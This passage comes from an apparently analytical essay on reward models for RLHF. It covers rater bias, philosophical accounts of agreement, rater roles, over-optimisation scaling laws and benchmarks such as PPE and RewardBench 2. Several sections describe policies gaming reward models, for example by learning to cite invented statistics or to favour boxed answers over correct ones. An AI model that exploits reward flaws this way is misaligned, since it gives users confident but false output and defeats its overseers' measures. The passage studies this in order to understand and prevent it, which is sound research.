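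Elle concludes that reward models consistently favour some groups' opinions, but the way scores are converted to probabilities could also explain this result. A model that gives all four options about robots the same score assigns each a probability of 25%. It favours no option, yet its alignment with the group above is 0.92, higher than the 0.86 of the model that correctly identified the group's most common answer. With a group in which 70% choose "definitely happen" and 10% choose each other option, the same model's alignment is only 0.70.

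If each of the seven models gave the options in a survey question fairly similar scores, it would match groups whose answers are spread out better than groups whose answers are concentrated. The groups would then rank in the same order for every model, even if the models scored different opinions highest. This could also explain why people with extreme political views rank low, since they probably give more concentrated answers to political questions. A researcher could test this explanation by ranking the groups by their alignment with a model that scores every option equally. If the order barely changed, the study would be weak evidence about which opinions reward models favor.

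In PRISM, each participant scored responses to their own prompts, so different groups judged different conversations. A group could therefore have lower alignment because its members asked harder or more contentious questions.

Elle also tested for stereotypes, using questions whose correct answers don't depend on anyone's opinion. In one, a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of a bombing, and the text gives no reason to suspect either, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The models varied widely. Beaver never gave its highest score to a "can't tell" answer, while a small OpenAssistant model strongly favoured such answers, which is a fault when the text does identify the culprit. All the models did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups.

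One possible remedy is to tell the reward model whose views to adopt. Elle tried adding a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question with the person's answer. None reliably improved alignment with the target group, and most models did better without them. The changes were statistically significant because the data set was large, but the effect sizes were only 0.06 to 0.15.

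Elle ran the models between March and November 2024. The largest had 13 billion parameters, so newer reward models may behave differently, especially if they follow instructions better. Choosing between survey options is also very different from scoring a full response. A model might score "a very good thing" above "a somewhat bad thing" because it rewards positive wording, but still score an essay on the same topic by its arguments.

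Dialect allows a more direct test, because a researcher can write the same content in two dialects and compare the scores. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025), cited by Elle, reports that reward models are biased against African American Language. Such a bias matters in training even if the model's opinions are balanced, because a policy can raise its score by avoiding the dialect.

### The case for pluralism

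González Barman and colleagues argue that a more varied rater pool would make language models more accurate as well as fairer. They start from the philosopher Helen Longino's view that communities produce knowledge collectively, and that its quality depends on how they organise their work and handle their members' values. As John Stuart Mill argued, people often notice the flaws in a view only when they compare it with a rival. What they notice also depends on their position in society. For example, primatologists explained social hierarchies mainly through male behaviour until more women entered the field.

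González Barman and colleagues argue that raters with a wider range of values need not make a model less objective, even though moral and political values might seem to have no place in judging facts. They draw on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that deciding whether there is enough evidence to accept a claim depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong, which is a value judgment. On this view, objectivity comes from balancing different values, or from open discussion among people who hold them.

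Raters, however, usually work alone, without hearing each other's reasons, and the training procedure combines their labels by formula. In the example with two groups, the rater pool included the smaller group, but the reward model still scored the larger group's preferred response higher on every disputed pair. The philosophical argument therefore supports changing how developers combine judgments at least as much as changing whom they recruit.

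González Barman and colleagues accept this and suggest several changes. Raters could discuss their disagreements and revise their judgments over several rounds. Developers could train several reward models for groups with different values, or give more weight to raters who know the subject. A panel of people with varied backgrounds could write the instructions, which a company's researchers usually write now. Ouyang and colleagues likewise suggested training models that can adapt to a particular group's preferences. Elle's results indicate that describing the group in a prompt is not enough, at least for older reward models.

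The first practical difficulty is deciding whom the raters should represent. A panel that mirrors the whole world is hardly possible, and a pool balanced by nationality and gender may still be unbalanced by class or religion. Choosing which differences matter is a value judgment. It's a separate question whether even a perfectly representative pool would have the authority to decide what a good response is.

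A varied pool of raters will also include people with racist or sexist views. González Barman and colleagues would exclude such values from the instructions and suggest using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to set the boundary, since many countries have formally accepted it. Someone would still have to apply it to individual ratings and decide whether an unusual label is a mistake, a prejudice or a legitimate view that the instructions overlooked.

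Choosing raters for variety may also conflict with choosing them for expertise, because a broad sample of the public contains few people who can check a proof or a drug dosage. González Barman and colleagues mention that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023, and ask whether feedback from a more varied group of users could have such effects. Those figures don't connect the fall to the raters, but the general concern is reasonable. One answer is to use specialists for questions with checkable answers and broad pools for questions about values, but many requests involve both. For example, someone who asks whether to stop a medical treatment needs accurate facts and advice that respects what they care about.

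Recruiting raters costs less than it might seem. PRISM's 1,500 participants earned £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, which comes to about £15,750 in total, or 23 pence per score. Having several people judge the same response is more expensive because each extra label adds to the cost. For this reason, OpenAI had only one contractor label most of InstructGPT's comparisons. With one label per comparison, a developer can't see where raters disagree.

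## Can agreement among raters settle what the right judgment is?

Even if every rater in a perfectly representative pool preferred the same response, their agreement would show what people like but might not make that response the right one. Some philosophers have argued that agreement helps determine what counts as correct, at least when people follow rules or judge art. Their arguments could support using rater agreement as a standard, but only if rater pools resemble the communities those philosophers had in mind.

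### Plus and quus

The most discussed of these arguments comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Kripke was presenting an argument he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, without fully endorsing it, so philosophers usually credit it to "Kripke's Wittgenstein". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains it with a simple sum. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Faced with 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" they have always meant a different function, "quus":

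$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both below } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum this person has ever done fits quus as well as plus. If they want to go on using the word "plus" as they always have, perhaps they should answer 5. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125, but asks what made this person's word "plus" stand for addition.

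The obvious replies all have problems. The person might say they had a general rule in mind, such as counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can ask what made "counting" mean counting. They might instead point to their disposition to give the sum, but nobody has a disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, and people's dispositions include their mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and if dispositions fixed meaning, 28 would be correct for whatever they meant by "plus". A disposition also determines only what a person will say, and the question was what they should say.

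In his "sceptical solution", Kripke concedes that no fact about the person alone answers the sceptic. He then asks when other people are entitled to say that someone means addition. They may say it of Jones if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums, and if his mistakes look like slips in a shared procedure. Forgetting to carry once wouldn't count against him, but answering 5 to 68 + 57 would. This practice is useful because someone buying five apples needs a grocer who adds the same way, and it has to continue because new sums keep coming up.

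A developer can't cite Kripke's account of rule-following to show that the majority label is correct by definition. Kripke warns readers not to confuse his account with a theory that defines the sum of two numbers as the answer nearly everyone would give. The account is about when we may say that someone is following a rule, and if everybody miscalculated a long sum, their total would still be wrong. At most, the account supports counting a rater as applying the same idea of "helpful" as the others if the rater agrees with them on clear cases and makes understandable mistakes elsewhere.

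Many philosophers reject Kripke's solution. On a common reading, it holds that statements about meaning do something other than state facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection that, whatever these statements do, there must still be correct and incorrect ways to use them, and the sceptic can ask what fixes that difference for a whole speech community as much as for a single speaker. John McDowell thinks the puzzle rests on the mistaken assumption that we must interpret a rule before we can follow it. David Lewis thought addition is simply a more natural thing to mean than quaddition, because adding large numbers continues what we did with small ones and quadding doesn't.

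### Negotiation and good judgment

Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, gives agreement a different role. He thinks rules are real and asks how creatures like us could have come to follow them. These creatures would first become sensitive to patterns, such as what tools have in common. By acting together, they would come to treat a pattern as something they were all aware of. By teaching and learning from one another, they would realise that when two people classify the same thing differently, at least one isn't judging properly.

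Pettit's 1990 article *The Reality of Rule-Following* describes how people negotiate discrepancies between their judgments and those of others, or between their own judgments at different times. They look for a cause, such as poor light, and discount the judgments it affected. On this view, agreement matters because of how people reach it. A majority vote leaves out the negotiation, since nobody finds out why the minority disagreed.

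Pettit accepts that people mostly follow rules out of habit, but he thinks they are still in control if something would alert them to a mistake. Someone might take a pepper for a tomato and realise when they bite into it. Raters rarely get that kind of warning, because they pick a response and move on without having to rely on it. Anthropic's workers often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work, which they would have discovered by clicking on them.

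David Hume argued in his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste* that the standard is the joint verdict of good judges, meaning critics who have good sense, delicate perception, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He illustrated delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a wine that everyone expects to be excellent. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The company laughs at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

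In that story, the majority is wrong and the two best judges disagree about the flaw. A developer who kept only raters who agreed with the majority would have dropped both. Hume also accepted that temperament or the customs of their age and country can lead good judges to differ without either being at fault.

The standard objection to Hume is that his account is circular, because we need to know which works are good to identify the good judges. In his wine-tasting story, the key found in the barrel independently confirms the tasters' judgment, but nothing comparable can confirm a judgment about a poem. Developers face the same problem when they select raters who agree with the researchers' own answers, because this assumes that the researchers are good judges.

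### How rater pools compare

The table compares these communities with a typical pool of paid raters.

| | Kripke's speakers | Pettit's rule-followers | Hume's judges | Paid raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Anyone whose use of words others can rely on | People who act together and teach each other | The few with the right abilities | People a company hires, often after a test |
| Shared training | Growing up with the language | Teaching across generations | Long practice with many works | Written instructions and some examples |
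| Duration | Indefinite | Generations | Verdicts that last for centuries | The length of a project |
| Giving reasons | Possible, but reasons run out | Part of settling a discrepancy | Critics point out what others missed | Often not required |
| Correction | Mutual | Mutual, and of one's own past judgments | Later judges can overturn a verdict | Mainly by the developer |

The most important difference is that in the philosophers' communities, anyone may turn out to be wrong and others can show them why. Paid raters usually judge alone, and if the company drops those who disagree too often, those raters lose the chance to persuade anyone.

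The shared chat room for InstructGPT was a partial exception. Contractors could ask OpenAI's researchers about hard cases, such as whether a response was harmful. The answers let the pool extend its standard to cases the instructions hadn't covered, much as a community does when it keeps a practice going. But it was mainly the researchers who corrected the contractors, and the published procedure described no way for contractors to overrule an answer.

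Reviewing and discussing each other's judgments can help raters agree when more detailed instructions don't. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. The researchers on OpenAI's summarisation project agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, well above their usual rate. But discussion can also make people defer to a confident colleague, so higher agreement doesn't prove that the judgments got better.

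### What people can put into words

Raters can explain their choices only as far as they can put their standards into words. Spangher and colleagues estimated how well written criteria can explain people's judgments. They collected 317 million judgments, including upvotes, prizes and editors' decisions, that communities had already made about 2.8 million texts. The texts came from coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour.

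For each of 42 prediction tasks, the researchers used several methods to search for criteria that predicted the community's choices. Programs checked some criteria, such as whether code passed its tests, and a language model scored others, such as whether a story kept its rhythm. One model then predicted the choices from these scores alone. Another model also read the texts and learned directly from past choices. The researchers call the difference between the two models' performance the articulability gap.

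In a Reddit writing forum where upvotes measured popularity, the criteria ranked a popular story above an unpopular one 66.5% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the full model. Guessing would score 50%, so the criteria account for 16.5 of the full model's 29.2 points above guessing, or 57%. Across whole fields, written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and academic peer review.

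The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgment, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. This is consistent with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea that groups share some norms that their members learn by taking part and can't fully write down, but the researchers don't claim to have measured such knowledge. A full model can also learn clues unrelated to quality, and the researchers estimate that removing these from the Reddit task would lower its score from about 79% towards 73%. Against that lower score, the written criteria would account for about 72% of the predictable preference. The gap also depends on the language model that scored the criteria, since a better model might get more information from them.

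These results support training on people's choices as well as on written rules, because choices can contain information that the rules leave out. When the two kinds of model disagreed about which academic papers were likely to be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the other. But nobody can check the unwritten part of a standard by asking for reasons. If a reward model predicts choices better than any list of criteria, it may have learned the community's taste or a shortcut that happens to match it.

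Paid raters might also show a smaller or larger gap than these communities. Academics spend years reading and reviewing, which teaches them what their field values, whereas a contractor may have only the instructions as a guide.

### Many rules fit the same labels

Kripke's example shows why matching raters on a test set can't by itself establish which standard a reward model has learned. Suppose a model matches the majority label on all 1,000 pairs in a test. Each new pair can be judged in two ways, so there are 1,024 ways to judge the next ten, all compatible with the perfect score.

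The reward model that relied on boxed answers had learned something close to a real quus, because "prefer the solution with the box" and "prefer the correct solution" led to the same verdicts until researchers swapped the formats. This case also makes Lewis's reply less reassuring for developers. Even if addition is more natural than quaddition, looking for a box is much simpler than checking a proof, so a training method that favours simple rules could easily teach the model the wrong one.

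Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the argument to language models. They note that Kripke's speakers are judged against a continuing practice, while a model under test is judged only against "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". A held-out set of preference pairs is such a record. A teacher who suspected a pupil of looking for boxes would set a problem without one, but a fixed test contains only the problems someone thought of beforehand.

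In one experiment, Barman and colleagues used 214 pairs of school mathematics problems. The problems in each pair needed the same calculation but had different stories and numbers. In the first problem of one pair, Janet's farm produces 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for \$2 each. The model had to write a general formula, $(a-b-c)d$, and then apply its own formula to the second problem, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for \$17 each.

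When they only had to solve the second problem, two Qwen3 models scored almost the same, 91.6% for the larger and 90.2% for the smaller. When they had to apply their own formulas, the larger scored 86.9% and the smaller 72.0%, a difference that an ordinary benchmark would mostly have missed.

In another experiment, models had to add numbers digit by digit using a given rule and write out every step. The larger Qwen3 model got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but followed the steps correctly in only 24 of those 90. With 35-digit numbers, it got 39% right. This is weaker evidence of a quus-like rule, because a model that reaches the right total by another method is still adding, and people also make more mistakes on longer sums. Kripke's account allows for slips, and accuracy alone can't show whether the wrong answers look like slips. The models are also well behind the best of late 2026, and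 none of them is a reward model.

### Ordinary induction and shared mistakes

Developers may not need Kripke to explain this problem, because theirs is the more familiar one of predicting untested cases from tested ones. Kripke's sceptic asks which function a person meant, and the question would remain even if we knew everything about the person's past, mind and dispositions. Anyone with a scalar reward model can find out how it would score a new response by running it.

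Statistics can also deal with part of the difficulty. If a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly drawn pairs, a developer can be 95% confident that its error rate on further pairs from the same source is below about 0.3%, because a model with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. That bound doesn't extend to pairs from a different source, an ordinary limit on induction. Barman and colleagues distinguish Kripke's problem from doubts about induction, but their experiments mostly bear on induction, because the right answer in each was known in advance and the only uncertainty was whether the model would give it.

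Kripke's question becomes relevant when nobody has settled what the right answer would be. Suppose a company wrote its instructions for raters when chatbots could only talk, and its new model can also send emails. Past labels may fit both a standard that favors sending the email at once and one that favors asking first. More data about the old cases won't decide between them. In his 1939 lectures on mathematics, Wittgenstein said that continuing a series of numbers was more like making a decision than having an intuition, though he thought it more helpful to say that we all do it the same way. People may not yet share a way of judging a new kind of task, so somebody has to choose the standard.

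A different objection applies to any account that relies on a community. If an individual goes wrong by departing from the community's practice, it is unclear how the whole community could go wrong. If everyone forgot to carry, they would all agree that 19 + 19 is 28, and nobody would correct the mistake. The philosopher Claudine Verheggen, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that people need contact with the world as well as with each other to grasp that they might be mistaken. If these people counted the apples in two heaps of 19, they would get 38 instead of 28.

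What agreement can establish depends on the question raters are answering. Some judgments can be checked independently. A developer can run the code, follow the link or look up the dose, and so discover a mistake that every rater shared. No such check exists for other judgments, such as which of two jokes is funnier. It is also harder to say what a shared mistake about a joke would be, although Hume would allow that a whole society's prejudices could distort its taste.

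### Coyne's three roles for raters

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely say what role their raters play. He distinguishes three roles, and agreement among raters means something different in each.

In the role he calls extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. A label is right if the designers would have chosen it, so the designers can always overrule a rater. The natural test of raters' labels is whether they agree with the designers'. Agreement between raters is also useful, because it suggests they all understood what the designers want.

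When designers don't know the answer to a factual question, such as whether a drug dose is correct, agreement among raters can also be evidence of the answer. If three independent raters are each right 70% of the time, the majority will be right 78% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right just 35% of the time, so developers need raters who know the subject.

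When the question is what a community thinks, such as whether people would find a song lyric offensive, raters serve as a poll. A split vote may then be an accurate result, and the developer should record the size of the split instead of reducing it to a yes or no.

The third role is authority, in which raters have some right to decide how the model should behave. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. An individual contractor has no such right, but a group might if its members were a random or representative selection of the public and the designers had agreed to accept its decisions. His example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but whether the chatbot should say so is a question about public life, and he thinks the public should have a say in it.

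| Role | Whom to recruit | What disagreement between raters suggests | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Someone has misunderstood the designers | Agreement with designers and between raters |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Someone is wrong | Agreement between raters, and known answers where they exist |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample | The community is divided | How well the sample represents the community |
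| Authority | A random or representative panel | The public is divided | Whether the procedure was fair and the designers kept to it |

When raters represent a divided public, Coyne advises against using coefficients such as kappa and alpha to validate their labels. Suppose 70% of the public prefers one response and 30% the other. Two randomly chosen people will agree only 58% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.16 if the responses appear in random order. Even an honest and representative panel would therefore fail most quality thresholds.

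His advice is right about pass marks, but developers still have reasons to measure agreement. They can't report that the public is divided without comparing people's answers, and a poll can include careless respondents. Developers can check a poll better by testing whether each person repeats their own choice and whether a second sample gives the same overall split.

If raters have the authority to decide, a fair vote may settle what the chatbot should do, as an election settles who governs, but it doesn't make the losing side's view false. The raters in PRISM are more representative than most, but no developer had committed to following their scores. Coyne warns that a company could claim its raters had made a decision while keeping control itself, for instance by screening them for agreement with its staff. The raters would then seem responsible for harmful outputs even though they never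 had the power to decide.

### Testing the roles on Anthropic's data

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, and this is hard to dispute because its designers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's 2022 data on helpfulness and harmlessness is a harder case. He classifies it as evidence because the team mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, didn't filter workers by agreement, and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd".

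That description fits the team's intentions, but it is unclear what the labels were evidence of. If they were evidence about facts, the workers needed to know the subjects or check the claims, but Anthropic selected them mainly for the quality and variety of their conversations. Coyne thinks this shows the team wanted people who could think about complex questions, but someone can write a sophisticated conversation without noticing that a link is broken. If the labels were evidence about a community's preferences, the sample was poor because a few workers supplied most of the data.

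Parts of the process also look like extension, including the researchers' spot checks of workers' writing and their Slack channel for discussing hard cases. Coyne counts the channel as a mild case of "self-defeat", in which one part of a process undermines another, because the researchers' opinions could dilute the workers' independent judgment. Whether that happened depends on how people used the channel. It resembled OpenAI's chat room if workers mostly asked questions and researchers mostly answered them. It was closer to the peer review that made food inspectors more consistent if workers challenged each other and the researchers, but then their labels would no longer be independent in the way the majority-vote calculation requires.

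These roles are most useful for interpreting the 63% agreement between Anthropic's workers and its researchers. If the workers were meant to extend the researchers' judgment, that would be a serious failure, because more than a third of the labels would be wrong by the researchers' standard. If the questions were factual, one side or the other would often have been mistaken, but the agreement rate wouldn't show which. If the labels were evidence about a community, the disagreement might show only that researchers and workers have different tastes. If the workers had been a panel with the authority to decide, the researchers' disagreement would not have mattered.

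No single role fits everything the workers judged. "Helpful" covers accuracy, tone, length and more, and accuracy isn't a matter of taste in the way cheerfulness is. Coyne therefore recommends separate processes for separate qualities, each with its own raters, instructions and checks. Anthropic did this to a small extent by collecting separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

If the labels are split up, the developer must combine several scores into one reward. Someone has to decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to tone, or helpfulness relative to harmlessness. Coyne points out that this decision raises the same choice between extension, evidence and authority. If the designers set the weights themselves, a representative panel could decide every individual comparison and still have little influence over how the trained model behaves.

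## Do these tests predict how well a reward model trains a language model?

A reward model can agree closely with raters on held-out pairs and still train a policy to write bad responses. Over-optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, including kinds that rarely appear in the fixed test set.

Suppose a reward model ranks 95% of ordinary pairs correctly but badly overrates answers that cite made-up statistics. The initial policy writes such an answer once in every 1,000 responses, so only about 0.2% of random pairs contain one. Even if the reward model gets all of those pairs wrong, its accuracy falls only to 94.8%, a drop too small for an ordinary test to detect.

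Training changes how often each kind of response appears. With the usual penalty for moving away from the initial policy, the policy that maximizes the training objective multiplies each response's initial probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the response's score and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose answers with invented statistics score one point higher than all other answers, which score the same, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Answers with invented statistics then become $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to the others, and their share rises from 0.1% to about 96%.

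Best-of-n sampling optimizes less strongly against the reward model, which only picks the highest-scoring of $n$ responses to each prompt. With 16 responses per prompt, only 1.6% of prompts would have a response with invented statistics for the reward model to pick. With 1,000 responses, 63% would.

### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this failure develops. Human labels at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. When they optimised responses against each proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy's score kept improving.

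They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the initial policy, which is zero when the two give every response the same probability and grows as they separate. With $d$ for the square root of that divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ reflects how quickly optimisation helps at the start, and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

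Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could move further from its starting point before their errors outweighed the gains. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. The usual penalty for moving away from the initial policy had the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score at any given distance, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

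Random error explains part of the shortfall. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, picking responses with high scores partly means picking those with high noise. When noise and quality vary equally, quality rises only half as much as the score. But it still rises, so this kind of noise can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but past some length quality may stop rising while the proxy's score keeps going up.

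Over-optimisation also happens when developers train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

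### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of preference dataset size. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on the policy's KL divergence.

Their derivation treats training as a search for the best item in a large collection. Each possible response has a true quality drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ independent draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average when $n$ is large. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about the rest, the gain can't exceed what someone would get by picking the best of those. Staying close to the initial policy imposes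 a separate limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together,

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The researchers also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons can come within a constant factor of this bound.

In practice, $K$ should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller $K$ leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, $K$ is close to $\log n - 1$ for large $n$, so when the number of comparisons doubles, the number of responses to choose from can roughly double too.

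To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and had each choose among up to 8,192 responses to 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so it isn't clear from these results whether the square root belongs in the formula. The evidence for the square root was clearer with the larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

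The returns from adding comparisons diminish quickly. Under the fitted curve, repeating the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

The pattern also held when the researchers added noise by reversing 33.6% of the labels. By the earlier formulas, two raters this noisy would agree on only 55% to 66% of pairs, less often than most of the human pools described above. The law still needs testing with human labels and full reinforcement learning, because no people labelled anything in this study and the researchers selected or reweighted existing responses without training a policy.

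### Preference Proxy Evaluations

To find out which validation test a developer should trust when choosing a reward model, someone has to train language models with several reward models, rather than rely on simulations, and ask people to judge the results. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* to validate their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

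PPE has two parts. PPE Preference, which Liu and colleagues used to test their reward models, contains Chatbot Arena votes from 6,120 people comparing 20 language models. PPE Correctness contains 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 responses that a program can mark right or wrong. All 32 responses to a prompt come from the same language model, as they would in training, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising which model wrote the better answer.

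The benchmark computes 12 metrics across 12 domains. The metrics for the human pairs include pairwise accuracy, several measures of confidence, and how well the reward model's ranking of the 20 language models matches the human ranking. The metrics for the correctness prompts include accuracy on pairs of right and wrong answers and how often the reward model picks a right answer as the number of responses grows to 32.

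Frick and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with nine reward models. The language model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the team built a set of preference pairs, with the response it scored highest as the winner and another of the 16 as the loser. They trained one copy of the language model on each set, using direct preference optimization, the method of Rafailov and colleagues. The copies were on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, where visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models they were judging.

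The best copy scored 1,216 and the original model scored 1,178, so the copy would win about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine reward models produced copies that scored slightly below the original. One of those four had 340 billion parameters and another had 20 billion. A 7-billion-parameter reward model from the same family as the 20-billion-parameter one produced a copy that scored 31 points higher than the larger model's copy.

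Pairwise accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of these results. Agreement with the human ranking of the 20 language models had almost no correlation with them, probably because a reward model compares responses from one policy during training, so ranking 20 different models is not much help. Accuracy on the correctness prompts also predicted the results, though less well, and mathematics was the most informative of the five benchmarks.

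A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the Arena results better than its average accuracy did. When Frick and colleagues summarised accuracy by the lower scores across categories such as coding and hard prompts, the correlation with those results reached 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category, which is consistent with the example of invented statistics.

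Nine reward models are too few to establish much about whether these tests predict training results. The paper's headline correlation is 0.77, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many combinations of metric and category, and the highest of many noisy correlations tends to be too high. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome, but this correlation is unreliable because the team had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, which narrowed the range of scores.

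The experiment also favours the human-preference metric, since visitors to the same website supplied both the test labels and the final votes. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final results for style, that metric's correlations fell slightly, but the correctness metrics' correlations didn't. All the training pairs also came from the original model, so the policy had little chance during training to produce new kinds of response that the reward model overrated.

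### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested far more reward models, but judged the results with automated benchmarks instead of human votes. Its test set has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are unreleased requests that people had made to chatbots. Using unreleased requests reduces the risk that a reward model was trained on them. In most domains, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%.

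| Domain | Prompts | How the researchers decided which responses were right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked the instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among generated answers, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied written criteria, then people checked |
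| Focus | 495 | Wrong responses answered a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers wrote questions with several right answers and checked them |

The labels mostly concern correctness, so a high score isn't evidence that a reward model agrees with a pool of raters. In the ties domain, a reward model should score every colour of the rainbow above any wrong answer without strongly favouring red over green. The paper's highest-scoring model, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, averaged 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions.

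RewardBench 2 scores predicted performance in best-of-n sampling well. Each of 113 reward models picked the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks, which covered mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other areas. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. A high correlation is easier to obtain with such a wide range of reward models, so this result is weaker evidence that the benchmark can help someone choose between two good ones.

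The result was different for reinforcement learning, where Malik and colleagues trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 reward models. Very low scores on RewardBench 2 were somewhat predictive of poor training, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not improve the policy.

The failures mostly involved reward models built from a different starting point than the policy. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B, but different teams trained them further. Reward models built on the Instruct version scored well on the benchmark but gave poor results when used to train the Tulu policy, so belonging to the same model family was evidently not enough. Results also suffered when the reward model and the policy were trained on different kinds of prompts.

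Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own reward model from their policy's starting point, using a high-scoring model's recipe, instead of downloading the finished model. The advice is sensible, but the experiment used only one initial policy, so it can't rule out that reward models built on Llama Instruct are poor for reinforcement learning in general. Training a Llama Instruct policy with both kinds of reward model would help settle this.

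Neither benchmark tests whether a reward model gives the same result when the wording changes. The closest evidence on consistency comes from Wu and colleagues and Shen and colleagues, who reported improvements in trained or selected responses, but their experiments were too small to show that a consistency score predicts success in training.

### Accuracy and reward variance

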